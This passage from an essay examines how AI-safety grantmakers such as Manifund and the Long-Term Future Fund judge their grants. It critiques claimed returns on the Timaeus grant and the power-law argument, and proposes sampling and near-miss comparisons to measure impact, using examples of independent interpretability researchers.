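The last row corrects for dilution, which Manifund left out. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If new donors took 20% of Timaeus in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original share, and their return would shrink in proportion.

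However, a grant is money for an organisation to spend, not a valuation, which investors base on what they expect a company to earn. Resolution is aiming for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years, and it needs a lot of computing power. If it could do the same research for half the cost and Coefficient gave it $80 million instead, Manifund's method would show half the return on the Timaeus grant, even though donors would have paid less for the same research.

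The $160 million shows that Coefficient has confidence in Resolution, which is some evidence of quality because Coefficient had given Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025 and could look at what the team did with it. But Resolution has only one funder so far, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient also expects to give away more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, so an organisation could receive a larger grant without doing better research.

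Manifund also can't take credit for everything that followed its grant. Timaeus had already applied to SFF, which gave it $455,000 that autumn. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, says Manifund's early support let the team start months earlier, so the $143,000 probably bought those months. Manifund argues that an early start is valuable when AI is advancing quickly, and that claim is much easier to defend than a figure of $7.6 million.

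### A few large successes

Supporters of small grants often argue that results follow a power law, meaning that a few are large enough to outweigh all the others. On this view, a funder should accept many failures for one success like Timaeus. The Timaeus grant was under 3% of the money Manifund's regrantors had given away, so if it really returned 53 times its cost, the programme would have been worthwhile even if every other grant had achieved nothing.

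The argument is plausible for research, where many ideas fail and a good one can be useful to thousands of people. It also discourages funders from backing only projects that are likely to succeed. But Manifund goes further by claiming that a few successes can prove the value of its programme.

By June 2026, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund's fundraising post describes seven projects as hits, chosen partly by asking an AI model to rank past grants. That is 3.5% of the projects, but it isn't a success rate, because the post doesn't report on the other 194 in the same way. Most of them may have failed, or half may have been modest successes. Manifund announced Neuronpedia's $2,500 grant in a batch of small grants that included $500 for a solar power app and $500 for a robotic limb, neither of which is on the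 list of hits.

A huge success is also weak evidence that a funder has good judgement. Suppose two funders each make 100 grants, and each grant has a 1% chance of becoming a huge success at the better funder and a 0.5% chance at the other. The better funder then has a 63% chance of at least one huge success, and the other has a 39% chance. A donor who learns that one of them has had a huge success should raise the odds that it is the better funder by a factor of only about 1.6. More than a third of the time, the better funder would have no huge successes.

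To test the power-law argument, a reviewer would have to examine all the grants or a random sample. If a random sample of 40 of the 201 projects included four successes, the estimated success rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 24%. A sample of 40 could easily miss the single largest success, so the reviewer should also check the biggest claimed successes separately.

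Evaluators would need to decide what counts as success before looking at the results. A good test might be whether anyone outside the project had used something it produced within two years of the grant. A judge who didn't know the funder's opinion could check that from public records. Requiring grantees to have done what they proposed would be too strict, since Bloom and Lin both succeeded after changing their plans.

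### Comparing people who just missed a grant

Counting successful grantees can't show what the grants changed, because good researchers may succeed without them. The best comparison is with rejected applicants, particularly those who nearly got funded.

Suppose a fund scores applications out of ten and supports every one that gets at least seven. Applicants who scored 7.1 and 6.9 are probably very similar, and luck may have decided which of them got funded. If 60% of those just above the line were still working on AI safety two years later, compared with 45% of those just below, the grants would probably explain much of the difference. Researchers can make this comparison for any kind of science grant, as long as the funder keeps its scores.

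The grantmaking.ai platform could provide a rough comparison of funded and unfunded applicants. It funded 33 projects in July 2026, while at least 58 others that its reviewers had endorsed got nothing. Because these groups are small, if half of the unfunded applicants stayed in the field, about 80% of the funded ones would have to stay for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. Some unfunded applicants will also find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less useful than they were.

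The Long-Term Future Fund could have compared applicants with similar scores from before and after it raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. But FTX collapsed at about the same time, so the later applicants also faced a worse job market and had fewer other funders to try.

In 2023 a reader asked the fund's managers how many recipients of its skill-building grants were doing useful work several years later. The managers had no public figures, but replied that their informal checks were encouraging and that they planned evaluations, mostly with outside groups. When the fund's chair stepped down that year, she named seven past grantees who stood out, but several of their grants funded other kinds of work, including a podcast, a forecasting site and a training programme.

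A funder's view of a past grant can also change when money becomes scarcer. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, recommended $200,000 for the forecasting site Manifold Markets in 2022 and later felt very good about it. By June 2023 he was less sure what the grant had been worth, partly because funding had become scarcer, which made $200,000 a greater sacrifice.

Short notes on individual grants can't replace a full evaluation. ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy* describes a $52,000 grant for six months of interpretability research in 2023 and reports that it had already led to a paper. The note dates from early in the grant period, too early to know whether other researchers would use the work.

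### What becomes of independent researchers

Progress reports describe difficult working conditions. Lin, who was working more than 70 hours a week, listed a lack of feedback first among the risks to Neuronpedia. He wanted people to tell him "quickly and bluntly" when an idea was useless, because he was doing all the programming, design and fundraising himself.

Bloom had more people to talk to, but his first two posts attracted little interest on LessWrong. Some researchers told him his slow progress might mean he should change direction. He switched, and then did better work with a supervisor. One respected researcher had told him he might be learning more alone than he would in an organisation, but Nanda had disagreed.

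Short grants also put financial pressure on projects. Neuronpedia's founder warned in a post about the site that its three-month grant was about to run out. In early 2024, Timaeus had enough money to last until October and was paying well below the usual rate for AI safety research. The team accepted the low pay for the time being but expected to lose excellent researchers if it continued.

All these people got more funding and continued their research. Someone who gave up after six months alone has little reason to post a progress report, so the published accounts probably make independent research look easier than it is. A useful survey would have to include people who left the field as well as those who stayed.

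Author affiliations give some evidence of where former grantees go. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, January 2025) lists Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent research. Bloom was at Decode Research and has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute. Jessica Rumbelow was at Leap Laboratories, a start-up she launched after receiving seed funding, according to ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*.

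With Long and Hoogland, that makes six people, of whom two joined an AI company, one joined a government institute and three started organisations. These six are easy to trace because they did well, so we can't use them to estimate how often independent researchers get such jobs. They also know each other's work, since Nanda supervised both Bloom and Conmy.

Whether a job at an AI company counts as success depends on what the funder wanted. Conmy's move to Google DeepMind is a good result if the funder wanted more people working on AI safety, and he can probably use models and computing power there that he could not have rented. But if the funder was paying outsiders to study questions that companies neglect, it has to find someone else to do that work. A funder could learn which outcome is more common by asking its grantees each year where they work and what they study, and asking rejected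 applicants the same questions.
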